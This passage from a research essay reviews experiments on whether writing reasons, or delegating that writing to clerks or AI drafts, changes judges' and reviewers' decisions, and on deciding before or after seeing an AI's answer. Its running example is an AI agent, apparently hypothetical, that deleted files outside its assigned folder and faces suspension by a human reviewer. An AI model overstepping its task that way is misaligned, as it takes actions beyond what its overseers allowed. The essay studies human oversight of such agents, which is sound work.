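Given these objections, the accounts can't be used to estimate how often writing reverses a decision, but the objections don't show that the effect is imaginary. Judges with different careers describe a similar experience, and Kennedy described his while the case was still open. Even a small reversal rate could matter a great deal to the people affected. At 1%, a court that decides 5,000 cases would reach a different result in 50 of them. The testimony therefore justifies running an experiment to measure the rate.

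### The comparison with law clerks

Clerks have long drafted most American court opinions, which is a problem if judges need to write in order to decide well.

McCormack compared AI with clerks in April 2026, in a reply to Arthur Gilbert, a retired California appeal judge. By her account, Gilbert asked ChatGPT for two paragraphs in his style, found them "not bad", and was horrified. She wrote that he was "an outlier of one" if he had never adopted a clerk's wording.

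The comparison is a good argument against the idea that judges must compose every sentence they sign. It is a weaker defence of premise 4, because a long-standing practice can still be harmful. In *Written Opinions in State Intermediate Appellate Courts*, Milner (2025) reviews research on writing as a form of thinking and concludes that too little is known about clerks' drafting to say whether it helps or harms decisions. She suggests that what matters may be that someone, either the judge or a clerk, writes the decision carefully.

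A clerk who can't make the judge's argument work can say so, and may press the point. Re expects AI to remove much of this pushback, since even judges who keep their clerks will have a tool ready to carry out any instruction. Judges would then get used to having their first instructions carried out without difficulty, and would be prompted less often to reconsider them.

In the federal appeals courts, clerks drafted most unpublished decisions, which made up about 74% of decisions on the merits in the year to September 1994. Wald thought most of the results were probably right, but worried that overworked judges would choose this easier route in close cases. AI drafting could tempt judges in the same way.

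McCormack's better argument is that judges are short of time. She describes a single mother whose motion has sat in a pile for 14 months and a defendant who has waited two years because nobody has had time to read his motion. Writing can't improve a decision that no judge has made yet, and a judge who saves three hours of drafting could spend them on the evidence. However, Re warns that judges might use the time to make their opinions more readable and entertaining, which would help their reputations more than the parties.

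Mixon, writing in the same legal newspaper two months after McCormack, writes that he can no longer assume a polished brief has thinking behind it and now has to check, so he does some of the work that AI saves the writer. He also rejects the idea that young lawyers can learn their trade by correcting AI drafts, because catching a plausible error requires the skill they are supposed to be learning.

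But Mixon says the machine is "no threat to a mind already formed". On that view, an experienced judge could delegate the writing fairly safely. The reviewer in the suspension case has less experience to rely on, since few people have spent years writing decisions about AI agents.

### Judging opinions by their quality

Eugene Volokh, a law professor, would object that this attention to process is misplaced. In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), he argues that courts should accept a system that reliably produces sound opinions, however it works. He proposes a contest in which a program and perhaps ten average human performers do the same tasks, and a panel of experts rates the results without knowing which are the program's. He would accept the program if it did at least as well as the average human. For legal opinions, the test is whether they persuade the panel.

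Missing the experience of getting stuck, which the judges describe, hardly matters if people who delegate the writing reach equally good decisions. The panel should therefore also compare the decisions people reach when writing alone and when using an AI draft, because a persuasive opinion for the wrong side could otherwise score well.

Volokh replies that if experienced judges find an opinion persuasive, they have accepted its reasoning, and nobody can reasonably ask for more. But the judges could also ask to see the best opinion for the other side, as Volokh himself suggests. In his simplest version, a judge dissatisfied with an AI draft can ask for one that reaches the opposite result. In another, the AI writes an opinion for each possible outcome and the judge adopts the most persuasive.

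Comparing a model's opinions for each side could replace part of the test that writing used to provide. The model's ability to argue either side isn't a problem as long as the judge can tell which opinion is better. Re similarly proposes requiring an AI to write a dissent to every opinion, ideally before the court decides. Volokh's simplest version has a weakness, because the judge must be dissatisfied with the first opinion before asking for another. A reviewer who receives a fluent memo agreeing with them has little reason to ask.

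Rating single opinions would also miss slow changes in the judges who sign them. Volokh concedes in a footnote that if AI entirely replaces junior lawyers, decades later there may be nobody left who can edit its legal work.

### When writing makes a decision worse

In their accounts, the judges assume that when someone changes a decision while writing, the new decision is better. Oldfather disputes this and sorts decisions into three kinds.

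In easy cases, writing doesn't change the decision. If a convicted man's only argument is that the jury shouldn't have believed a witness, he loses, because the law leaves that question to the jury. Delegating the explanation in such a case would be harmless, as stated in premise 4. In a second group of cases, the judge has to reason in logical steps, and writing helps by exposing a bad step.

Decisions in the third group depend on weighing many things that are hard to put into words, such as whether evidence would prejudice a jury more than inform it. Writing may lead judges to give too much weight in these decisions to whatever is easiest to say, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing. Oldfather admits that the experiments on written reasons are few and far removed from law. He expects that judges who believe writing improves thought will be more confident in a decision that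 writing has made worse, which would be a form of reinforcement.

The suspension involves more than one kind of decision. A reviewer can check whether the agent left its assigned folder by comparing the task with the log, and writing out that comparison should help. Deciding how far to trust the agent afterwards is closer to the third kind. An experienced reviewer might judge that well but have trouble explaining why.

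When a reviewer has an intuition they can't explain, recording the decision and letting a model write the reasons could be safer than writing them alone, because the reviewer wouldn't talk themselves out of a good intuition. But the stated reasons would then be even less likely to match the real ones. If the developer appealed, the reviewer would have to defend the model's explanation of a judgment they had never managed to explain.

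## Experiments on whether writing reasons changes decisions

Unlike judges' stories, an experiment can show how often writing reasons changes a decision, by comparing judges who write reasons before deciding with judges who don't. *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu 2018) reports this comparison for serving judges in China. Liu's dissertation, *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (2016), includes an earlier version of the paper's first two studies, with full figures.

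### Reasons before the verdict

In the dissertation, 145 judges on a training course in Zhejiang province read about a case in which three men robbed a woman in her car. She chased their motorcycle to get her wallet back and hit it, and one of the men died. The judges had to decide whether this was lawful self-defence or manslaughter, and set a sentence. About half also read that she was a government official, that the stolen money was a bribe she had solicited that day, and that a separate trial would deal with the bribe. Liu expected the bribe to make judges dislike the woman, although it had no bearing on self-defence.

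One group of judges went straight to the decision, a second had to write their reasons first, and a third had to wait a minute before the decision page opened. The judges also sentenced a worker who had stolen cash from colleagues after his pay was three months late. In this case, the extra fact was a recent prison sentence for theft, which Chinese law treats as grounds for a longer sentence.

| What judges did before deciding | Average sentence without the bribe (years) | Average sentence with the bribe (years) | Extra time for the bribe (years) | Extra time for the earlier theft (years) |
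|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.74 | 2.04 | 1.30 | 1.05 |
| Wrote reasons | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 1.01 |
| Waited one minute | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.85 |

Writing reasons first reduced the effect of the bribe by about three quarters. Judges who wrote reasons still added about a year for the earlier theft, so they weren't simply giving less attention to the facts.

However, each group had only about 25 judges. The reduction from writing was marginally significant, which means chance alone could produce one that large up to a tenth of the time. The reduction from waiting fell just short of that standard. The bribe may also still have had some influence on the judges who wrote reasons, and Liu concludes that writing reduces bias without eliminating it.

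Waiting had about the same effect as writing, so the benefit may come from thinking before deciding. Judges who wrote took 322 seconds on average, compared with 206 for those who decided directly, so any benefit required less than two extra minutes. Writing also lowered judges' confidence, which averaged 64% in the robbery case, compared with 72% among those who decided directly. Radiologists in the CT study, by contrast, felt more confident when they started from an AI draft.

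### The same task in a different order

Another experiment in the dissertation is closer to a decide-first workflow, because every judge wrote reasons and only the order of deciding and writing varied. In the case they decided, a poor man on a motorcycle hit someone while taking his wife, who was about to give birth, to hospital. The victim spent 56 days in hospital and lost more income than the man could easily afford to repay. Chinese law required full compensation, but sympathy might lead a judge to reduce it.

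Of the 37 judges who wrote their reasons before giving a verdict, 24 (65%) ordered full compensation, compared with 14 (32%) of the 44 who gave the verdict first and wrote their reasons on the next page. The average award was also about a third higher in the reasons-first group. The difference in verdicts is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.003), which makes this the dissertation's firmest result on the effect of writing reasons.

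The judges who gave the verdict first resemble a reviewer who types "suspend" and then writes the whole memo without AI. They did all the writing, but their decisions looked like those of people who hadn't thought the case through. They were more confident than the judges who wrote first (69% against 56%). Liu suspects that they convinced themselves by defending a verdict they had already given, which would be reinforcement without any AI. But Liu measured confidence only at the end, so writing first may instead have made the other judges less sure. The robbery case gives some support to this second explanation, since writing first lowered confidence there even compared with judges who went straight to a decision.

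An important limit of the experiment as a test of decide-first workflows is that it counted the verdicts judges entered before they wrote anything. A provisional decision is supposed to stay open until the person signs. Some judges who gave a lenient verdict might have changed it if Liu had asked them again after they wrote their reasons, as judges say they do when an opinion "won't write". The result therefore shows the drawback of making a final decision before writing reasons, and a decide-first workflow has that drawback only to the extent that people treat their provisional decision as final.

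Two other experiments in the dissertation suggest that writing reasons may work partly by putting judges in a more legal frame of mind. In one, judges considered the case of a kidnapped businessman who had killed an innocent person to save himself and his nephew. When the case file presented the arguments in ordinary language, 27 of 39 judges convicted him, compared with 19 of 43 when Liu put the same arguments into heavier legal language. In the other, judges who first answered a hard question about an unrelated legal definition also decided less impulsively, though the evidence was weaker.

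Liu designed the legal wording to add no information, yet the share of judges who convicted fell from 69% to 44%. If that result holds up, a model that turns "deleted files outside its task" into formal prose could change how the reviewer sees the case without adding any facts. But the judges read the legal language before deciding, so the effect could be smaller on a reviewer who has already chosen to suspend the agent.

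### Listing reasons for and against

A person can also reason before deciding by listing arguments on both sides. Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, using a postal questionnaire with 239 professional judges and 372 lay judges in Sweden. The questionnaire described an assault trial in which one witness had recently served two years for weapons offences, and asked how much this conviction damaged the witness's credibility. Some participants first had to list reasons why the conviction would damage it and reasons why it wouldn't.

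Listing reasons made little difference. Among professional judges, 79% of those who listed reasons considered the conviction irrelevant, compared with 76% of those who didn't. Seven of the 143 judges in the control group thought it clearly or strongly damaged the witness's credibility, while none of the 96 who listed reasons did. Zenker and colleagues calculated an 87% probability that listing reasons made professional judges treat the conviction as less relevant, which they call weak evidence. For lay judges the probability was 38%, so if anything listing reasons made them treat the conviction as slightly more relevant.

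Most participants disregarded the conviction without any help, so the exercise had little bias to remove. Fewer professional judges replied to the longer questionnaire, and the researchers excluded participants who were told to list reasons but gave none, so the judges who completed the exercise may have been more patient or less busy than those in the control group. The right answer is also unclear, because a weapons conviction might reasonably count a little against a witness. Zenker and colleagues had no independent standard, so they treated a difference between the groups as the sign of bias.

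A more encouraging result comes from a 2000 experiment, cited by Liu, in which Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeifer asked car experts to estimate prices after seeing an anchor. Experts who had to discuss reasons against the anchor moved less towards it. By analogy, a reviewer who asks why seven days might be too short would be less likely to keep that figure just because it was in the draft. The reviewer would have to notice the figure first, though, to think of asking this.

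### More rule-following, and whether that is better

In the motorcycle case, judges who wrote their reasons first followed the law more closely and gave less weight to the driver's poverty. Katz and Zamir's *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (2025) describes four preregistered experiments on hard cases of this kind, in which a formal rule points one way and fairness to the people involved points the other. *Judicial Decision Making*, a Bar-Ilan University page about Katz's research, reports that written justifications led to decisions that relied more on formal rules and less on fairness in the particular case.

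That is an improvement if the rule is good and judges would otherwise depart from it out of favouritism. People can plan around rules that judges apply consistently, and the next injured pedestrian shouldn't receive less because the driver has a sympathetic story. But rules can't anticipate every situation, and judges often have discretion so that they can handle the exceptions.

Having to write reasons may also push judges towards rules, because rules are easier to defend in writing. "The law requires full compensation" is a complete reason that few readers will dispute. If a judge writes "Full compensation would ruin this family", readers may ask how poor the family is and why the victim should bear the loss. A judge who finds the second argument hard to defend on paper might drop it even when it is right.

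The reviewer in the suspension case could face the same problem. Suppose the company has a rule that any agent that deletes files outside its task must be suspended, but the other team had asked the agent to delete those files. Writing the memo could remind the reviewer why the rule exists, or it could push them towards suspension because applying the rule takes one sentence and explaining the exception takes a page. So more rule-following doesn't by itself show that decisions improved. Liu's robbery case is better evidence of improvement, since few people would want a separate bribery allegation to add more than a year to a sentence for manslaughter.

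A model's tendency to favor rules could add to the problem. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared laypeople and legal professionals with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash across about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored fairness in their decisions and reasoning when told to follow the law, and they disregarded the rules when told to decide according to justice. Requiring the models to give reasons had little effect on their decisions, although it does affect people's.

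This weakens the idea that it doesn't matter whether a person or a machine writes the reasons. If giving reasons hardly changes a model's answer, having the model write them doesn't reproduce whatever effect writing them has on a judge. The model may also leave out considerations that influenced the judge. A judge who reduced a payment partly out of mercy could receive a draft that defends the reduction entirely on technical grounds. However, Katz and Zamir asked the models to decide cases, not to draft reasons for someone else's decision, and newer models may handle the conflict differently.

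### Reasons that leave out what mattered

Writing reasons can also help people defend a biased decision. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, studied how Chinese judges justify decisions that irrelevant facts have influenced. In one of their cases, a landlord let a tenant move in late, and judges awarded the tenant more when they read that the landlord had poor moral character.

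The judges could explain such decisions in many respectable ways. They could read a vague legal standard more strictly, argue about whether a law applied, find that a harm was or wasn't foreseeable, or draw a different conclusion from the same facts. Liu and Li therefore doubt that a reasoned opinion guarantees transparency. Someone reading the landlord judgment would see an argument about damages and could not tell that the judge might have awarded less against a nicer landlord.

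Legal practitioners' reasons can also omit an influence on their decisions. In *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, Katz asked 339 practitioners to interpret unclear laws. In one case, they decided whether leaving plastic water dispensers outdoors was littering, and the water was for either hikers or drug smugglers. Sympathy affected their decisions in two of the four cases, even when their written reasons didn't mention the fact that caused the sympathy. But Katz also cites a 2022 experiment by Klerman and Spamann in which irrelevant sympathies had no effect on 61 US federal judges deciding an ordinary car accident case.

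More realistic experiments have found similar gaps between decisions and stated reasons. In *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019) gave 48 judges up to 50 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real war crimes case. The judges had briefs, an agreed statement of facts, the trial judgment, the statute and one earlier decision, which the researchers varied. Software recorded what the judges read. They upheld the conviction 86% of the time when the earlier decision weakly favoured the prosecution and 82% when it weakly favoured the defendant, but only 40% when it strongly favoured the defendant.

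About 68% of the judges opened the precedent before the statute, and they spent more than three times as long on it. Yet only 14 of the 48 judges (29%) mentioned the precedent in their reasons. Among the other 34, it affected the outcome about as much as it did in the whole group.

The judges had an innocent reason not to mention the precedent, since China's highest court forbids judges to cite earlier cases as the basis of a judgment. They may have known that the precedent had influenced them. But someone who relied on those 34 sets of reasons would still conclude that it had played no part.

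US federal judges showed almost the reverse pattern in an earlier version of the experiment, *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016). The weak precedent had no detectable effect on their decisions, though according to Liu and colleagues the judges generally discussed it and often claimed to follow it. According to Katz, the judges were affected by whether the defendant was sympathetic, but none of them mentioned that.

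These experiments lower the standard for AI drafts in one respect. If judges who write their own reasons already omit what moved them, a draft that doesn't match a reviewer's real reasons isn't a new kind of failure. Writing may still have value, because it can improve a decision even if the text is a poor record of it. Liu's judges could have written nothing about the bribe and still benefited from spending two minutes on the law of self-defence. As Liu points out, Spamann and Klöhn also collected judges' reasons after the verdict, when writing them could no longer change it.

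### Justifying a decision before and after committing to it

Research on accountability, the expectation of having to justify oneself to others, helps explain why order might matter. In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock distinguished between people who already know they will have to explain themselves when they commit to a view and people who find out afterwards.

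Before people commit to a decision, they can still change their minds easily. If they don't know what their audience wants to hear, they tend to look for objections it might raise and check whether they can answer them. Lerner and Tetlock call this pre-emptive self-criticism. It works best when people expect the audience to be well informed, to care about accuracy and to judge how they reached the decision. If people already know what the audience thinks, they often move towards its view instead.

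Once people have committed to a decision, admitting a mistake is embarrassing, so the same pressure makes them look for arguments that they were right. A reviewer who expects questions from the agent's developer might ask about backups before typing "suspend". If the developer complains the next day, the reviewer is more likely to search the log for more evidence that the agent behaved badly.

Liu's order experiment fits this account, but another experiment in the dissertation doesn't fit it well. Before some of the judges decided, Liu told them that law students at Peking University would discuss their decisions and reasons, and found no effect. But only about 50 judges took part. Liu had also promised to keep their names secret, so they had little reason to worry about criticism, and the message may not have made them feel much more accountable.

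The third study in Liu's 2018 article is the closest to AI drafting. It examined judges delegating the writing of reasons, as American judges do with clerks, and found that delegation reinforced the judges' biases. This is direct evidence against premise 4 of the delegation argument. Judges who hand over the writing miss a chance to correct themselves, and may also end up more biased than if they had decided without written reasons.

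Accountability research suggests that writing reasons may affect decisions because judges who expect to write the opinion have to consider whether their arguments will hold up, a problem they could otherwise leave to the drafter. Another possibility is that reading the finished text reinforces the decision. If the first explanation is right, expecting an AI draft would affect the decision before the model wrote anything, and checking the draft carefully wouldn't undo that effect.

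A model could have a weaker effect than a human delegate, because judges know it will generate arguments for any conclusion they give it. The effect could instead be stronger if the model produces fewer objections than a clerk, as Re expects.

### When analysing reasons leads to worse choices

Thinking about reasons first doesn't always help. In a 1991 paper, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Students who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, but those who first had to analyse why they liked or disliked each jam agreed much less. A second experiment found a similar effect on students' choice of courses.

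Wilson and Schooler thought that people who are asked for reasons focus on whatever is easy to put into words, which may have little to do with how good the jam is. Someone might write that a jam is too lumpy and then rate it lower for lumps they would not otherwise have cared about.

Liu argues that this problem doesn't apply directly to judging, which is mainly analytical, whereas choosing jam is a matter of taste. The distinction is fair for a question like whether the agent left its assigned folder. It is less convincing for decisions about how far to trust the agent in future, which Oldfather would count among the matters that are hard to put into words. Nobody has shown that writing reasons makes such decisions worse, but Liu's experiments don't rule it out, because the cases mostly required applying stated legal rules to a short set of facts.

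### What deciding first may cost

The experiments suggest that reasoning helps most clearly when it comes before the decision. People who decide first may lose that benefit even if they write all the reasons themselves, because they may already have started defending their answer. In the Shenzhen court that Liu and Li describe, judges also decide before the model writes.

Someone who gets stuck writing reasons for a provisional decision has a second chance to notice a mistake, and having the AI write the draft could remove that chance. So if a decide-first workflow produces worse decisions than writing alone, part of the harm could come from deciding too early and part from handing over the draft. Having the person write the draft instead of the AI would fix only the second part.

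This inference is plausible but not strong. None of these experiments on people had an AI write the reasons. The main evidence on order comes from one case and 81 judges. The robbery experiment supports the broader claim about reasoning first, but its statistical evidence is marginal. The comparison groups also decided unusually fast. Liu's judges took about three and a half minutes to decide the robbery case directly, while in practice a judge may spend days with a file and talk to colleagues before reaching a provisional view. A judge who has already reasoned that much has less to gain from writing reasons before deciding.

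Liu's participants were real judges, but they read short invented cases on laptops and phones during a class. *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a review of the field, argues that only fairly realistic experiments, especially those with real judges, are likely to show how judges behave at work. A reviewer who suspends an AI agent after reading a one-page log may be in a rather similar position to Liu's judges, so Liu's results could apply better to quick administrative decisions than to long trials.

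The delegation result strengthens the concern because the judges handed over the writing itself. It isn't enough to estimate how often an AI draft would leave a wrong decision uncorrected, and the effect could be small for people who have already tested their reasons well. A reviewer could write three lines of reasons, including one against suspension, before typing "suspend". If the benefit comes from thinking first, as the one-minute wait suggests, those three lines might recover much of it, whoever writes the memo.

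## Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The delegation argument assumes, as premise 1, that the decision is complete before drafting starts. The usual way to limit AI influence is to make this premise true by having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In experiments that vary the order, people who answer first tend to rely less on the AI, which helps them when the AI is wrong and hurts them when it is right.

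People can commit to different degrees. A reviewer who thinks "suspend" while reading the log has a private view, which can shift without the reviewer noticing. Typing "suspend" into a form makes it a recorded provisional decision, which the reviewer can still change but can no longer misremember. Telling the agent's developer makes it a public commitment, and reversing it then means admitting a mistake to someone who may already be annoyed. The experiments below mostly test recorded answers that only the researchers would see. Research on accountability suggests that public commitments are probably harder to abandon.

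A form can also create a view that the person didn't have. If reviewers can't close it without entering a duration, those with no number in mind will type one and may then feel bound by it. Letting people write "undecided" avoids this, but they need that option before they see the AI's answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people who get AI advice are less willing to admit they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they are rewarded for accuracy.

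### Experiments that vary the order

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. The researchers call the last three designs cognitive forcing functions, because they push people to think before accepting a suggestion.

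When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for people using the forcing designs and 49% for people with no AI. The forcing designs therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. They also cut the share of people who accepted the wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%.

Across all the meals, however, the forcing designs barely changed accuracy (57% with them, 56% with AI but without them, and 42% for people working alone). Six of the 24 scored questions came with a wrong suggestion, so these averages imply accuracy on the other 18 of about 67% with the forcing designs and 72% without them. Participants did better when the suggestion was wrong, but they also rejected more correct suggestions, which roughly cancelled out the gain.

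These figures pool all three forcing designs, so they only roughly measure the effect of answering first. The designs didn't differ reliably from one another, and the paper doesn't report separate times for them. On the full task, which included choosing the replacement, the benefit when the AI was wrong was reliable only among people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Experts seem to be less affected by whether they see the AI's answer before or after making their own judgment. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's assessment alongside each image, while the other eight recorded their own diagnoses before seeing it and could then revise them.

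The radiologists who answered first ended up agreeing with the AI on 89% of findings, compared with 91% for the others. The gap is small partly because most dogs don't have most of the 33 findings, which leaves little to disagree about. When the AI flagged a finding, those who answered first reported it 65% of the time, while the others did so 71% of the time.

Answering first made little difference to overall accuracy (90% against 91%), and the AI alone did better than either group, at 94%. On the findings where Fogliato and colleagues expected experts to agree most, answering first raised accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong and lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. With so few radiologists, differences of this size are uncertain.

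Answering first took no extra time, with both groups averaging about 190 seconds per image. This surprised the researchers, but the radiologists who answered first often spent little time on the AI's assessment once it appeared. They changed only about 5% of the answers that conflicted with it.

Doctors working with a language model were more willing to reconsider their answers. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 doctors written cases based on real patients and a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its diagnoses with theirs. Doctors who answered first scored 75% before seeing the model's output and 82% afterwards, while those who saw the model's output first scored 85%.

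The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance. But doctors who saw the AI's answer first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most directly. They also took slightly less time, 631 seconds per case against 688. That difference was reliable only after the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions, which widened it to about a minute and a half.

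Doctors who had answered first improved their scores on those important decisions in 52 of 146 cases after consulting the model, and lowered them in 12. They may have revised more than the radiologists because the model gave reasons and set its diagnoses beside theirs, and because they had to choose whether to revise or keep each answer. The model's advice was also good, since it scored 87% on its own. The trial shows that people who commit to an answer first can still be willing to change it, but the trial is a poor test of whether committing first protects them from a bad model.

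### People change recorded answers anyway

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested a bad model. They based their task on RisCanvi, a system that predicts reoffending in Catalonia. Officials there see its rating before deciding and disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although about a fifth of the inmates it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend.

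In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read witness statements about three defendants and rated each one's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI gave the right rating for two defendants and the wrong one for the third. In the third case, 66% of the people who judged first were right before they saw the AI's rating, but only 43% were right after they saw it and could confirm or change their own rating. Among people who saw the AI's rating from the start, 34% were right at the same step, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

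Of the 74 people who judged first, only 10 ended up agreeing with the AI's wrong rating, while 32 settled on "medium". Counting only complete reversals would therefore have missed most of the harm.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) found a slower effect. Participants glimpsed groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. They then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. The researchers had trained the AI on slightly biased human answers, and it exaggerated the bias, classifying about 65% of groups as sad when only half were. When the AI disagreed with participants, they changed their answers 32.7% of the time.

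Participants' first answers changed too. Before working with the AI, they called 49.9% of the groups of faces sad. While they worked with it, this rose to 56.3% on average and 61.4% in the last block. They gave each of these answers before seeing the AI's answer for that group, so a log of the experiment would list their answer first every time, but they had already seen the AI's answers for many earlier groups.

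A similar drift could affect a reviewer who always decides first. After a month of drafts proposing seven days, the reviewer may type "seven days" before the next draft arrives, and it will look like their own idea in the record. However, people judging faces they have seen for half a second have little to go on except habit, so the drift could be smaller in decisions that people reason about.

Being good at a task beforehand doesn't seem to prevent this kind of influence. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had participants classify images of tissue by which of two colours was more common. In their third experiment, 197 people did this alone and with an AI, in random order. The AI was right about three quarters of the images and always wrong about one type.

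People who started without the AI misclassified only 7% of the images of that type, so they knew how to classify them. Once they began using the AI, their error rate rose to 37%, the same as that of people who had used it from the start. The people who had started with the AI still got 33% wrong after the researchers took it away. About 81% of participants had noticed that the AI made mistakes.

This experiment tested the effect of practice, not of committing to an answer first, because participants in the AI phase didn't have to classify an image before seeing the AI's label. It is evidence against relying on a reviewer's experience alone, but a reviewer who also recorded an answer before seeing the AI's in each case might have done better.

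Warnings may help a little. A follow-up study, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), found that people followed and absorbed the AI's errors less when they learned that it was wrong 20% of the time than when they learned that it was right 80% of the time. A general warning about errors and bias also helped, but people who were warned and used the AI still made more errors than people working alone. The warnings in the co-writing experiments did not help at all, perhaps because a slanted argument is harder to check than the colour of an image.

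### What commitment costs

People who have committed to an answer may give too little weight to what they see next. The veterinary radiologists who answered first kept about 95% of their answers that conflicted with the AI's, although the AI was more accurate than they were. When they had reported something the AI hadn't flagged, they said they would ask a colleague for help 6% of the time, compared with 11% for radiologists who had seen the AI's view from the start. Fogliato and colleagues cite research in which people who reversed a decision regretted it more, even though reversing had improved their results, so people may have learned to avoid reversing.

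Simply stating a choice can have this effect. *Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence* describes experiments in which people saw numbers or moving images in two parts and sometimes had to make a choice in between. When they had made one, the second part had less influence on their final estimate. The precision of the choice may also matter. *Belief updating in decision-variable space* finds that finer-grained choices pull later ones towards them more strongly. If this applies to written decisions, a reviewer who records "seven days" will change their decision less readily than one who records "a short suspension".

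People also look for evidence that supports a choice they have already made. *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs* describes an experiment in which participants made a choice and then gathered more information about the option they had chosen, especially if they were confident. They then tended to keep their answer even when it was wrong. The effect disappeared when the experimenter decided what information they saw.

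The problem remains when a model drafts the reasons and so selects what the reviewer sees, because the reviewer has told it which side to argue. Asking for reasons to suspend the agent has much the same result as looking only for evidence in favour of suspension, and takes less effort.

Even a balanced text could make people more confident in a decision they have already made. *Symmetrical choices and biased confidence during uncertain personality trait judgments* describes earlier findings that evidence on both sides affects what people choose, but their confidence afterwards depends mainly on the evidence for their choice. Suppose a memo gives two facts in favour of suspending the agent and two equally strong facts against. A reviewer who had already chosen suspension might count only the first two and become more certain, although the memo gave them no reason to be. The original experiments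 were very different, many of them using clouds of moving dots, and nobody seems to have tested this with memos.

### When deciding first improves accuracy

An invented example illustrates this trade-off. Suppose a reviewer has to choose between suspending an agent and leaving it running in 100 cases, and would decide 70 correctly without the AI. If the reviewer sees the AI's answer first, they adopt it in 60% of the cases where the two would have disagreed. If the reviewer answers first, they switch to the AI's answer in only 30% of those cases.

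If *p* is the reviewer's accuracy alone, *a* is the AI's accuracy and *s* is the share of disagreements in which the reviewer adopts the AI's answer, the final accuracy is

*p* + *s*(*a* − *p*)

Adopting the AI's answer corrects an error when the AI was right and the reviewer was wrong, and introduces one when the AI was wrong and the reviewer was right. The number of errors corrected minus the number introduced equals the number of cases the AI got right minus the number the reviewer got right.

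| Cases the AI gets right | Final score if the AI answers first | Final score if the reviewer answers first |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 82 | 76 |
| 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 40 | 52 | 61 |

A reviewer who decides before seeing the AI's answer makes six fewer correct decisions with the mostly right AI and nine more with the mostly wrong one. Deciding first makes no difference when the AI and the reviewer are equally accurate.

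The example assumes that the reviewer is as likely to adopt the AI's answer when it is wrong as when it is right. Deciding first could produce better results if it made the reviewer more selective. If the 90% AI's errors are independent of the reviewer's, the two disagree in 34 cases, and the AI is right in 27 of them. If the reviewer adopted half of those 27 answers but only a tenth of the 7 wrong ones, the final score would be about 83, slightly better than if the reviewer had seen the AI's answer first.

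The experiments offer limited support for deciding before seeing the AI's answer. Fogliato and colleagues found that answering first made radiologists agree less with the AI, whether or not it was right. In the subset of findings where they separated the results by whether the AI was right, the radiologists gained four points from answering first when it was wrong and lost two when it was right. At those rates, answering first would help overall only if the AI was wrong more than a third of the time. The AI in the study was wrong about 6% of the time across all findings.

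The AI in Vicente and Matute's experiment was right about most images but wrong about every image of one type. This is a more realistic danger than an AI that is mostly wrong, which few organisations would knowingly use. A model might be excellent at telling whether an agent left its assigned folder but very bad at estimating how long an investigation will take. Its average accuracy would then be a reason to let it answer every question first, even though the reviewer would do better to estimate the duration without it.

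### When the AI argues for the person's own answer

In all these experiments, the AI gave its own answer, which could conflict with the person's. In a decide-first workflow, the AI receives the reviewer's answer and argues for it. The main danger is then that the reviewer will keep a bad decision because the draft agrees with it, rather than abandon a good one because the AI disagrees.

When the AI in Glickman and Sharot's experiment agreed with participants, they changed only 0.3% of their answers. In a separate experiment, people who could change their answers without seeing anyone else's did so 3.97% of the time. This is limited evidence that the AI's agreement prevented most of the changes people would have made alone. Some of those changes were probably slips or guesses, and agreement from an AI that had judged the faces itself was a legitimate reason to feel surer. A draft from an AI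 instructed to agree gives no such reason, but it may still feel like support.

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) tests something closer to a written draft. Across four experiments, 782 people looked at photographs of strangers and chose character traits for them, first alone and then, for new faces, with help from an AI. In two of the experiments, this help was a description written by GPT-3.5. Participants already leaned towards gender stereotypes, and descriptions that fitted the stereotypes made them lean further. Descriptions that contradicted the stereotypes reversed the bias, though their influence generally spread less well than that of descriptions that reinforced it.

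A text that favours what people already think can therefore make their views more extreme. But the model reinforced a general tendency rather than an answer the participant had just given about the same face. The participant also hadn't asked for one-sided text, whereas a reviewer has, and so knows that the draft is one-sided. They might discount the draft for that reason, or they might forget that it is one-sided once they start reading.

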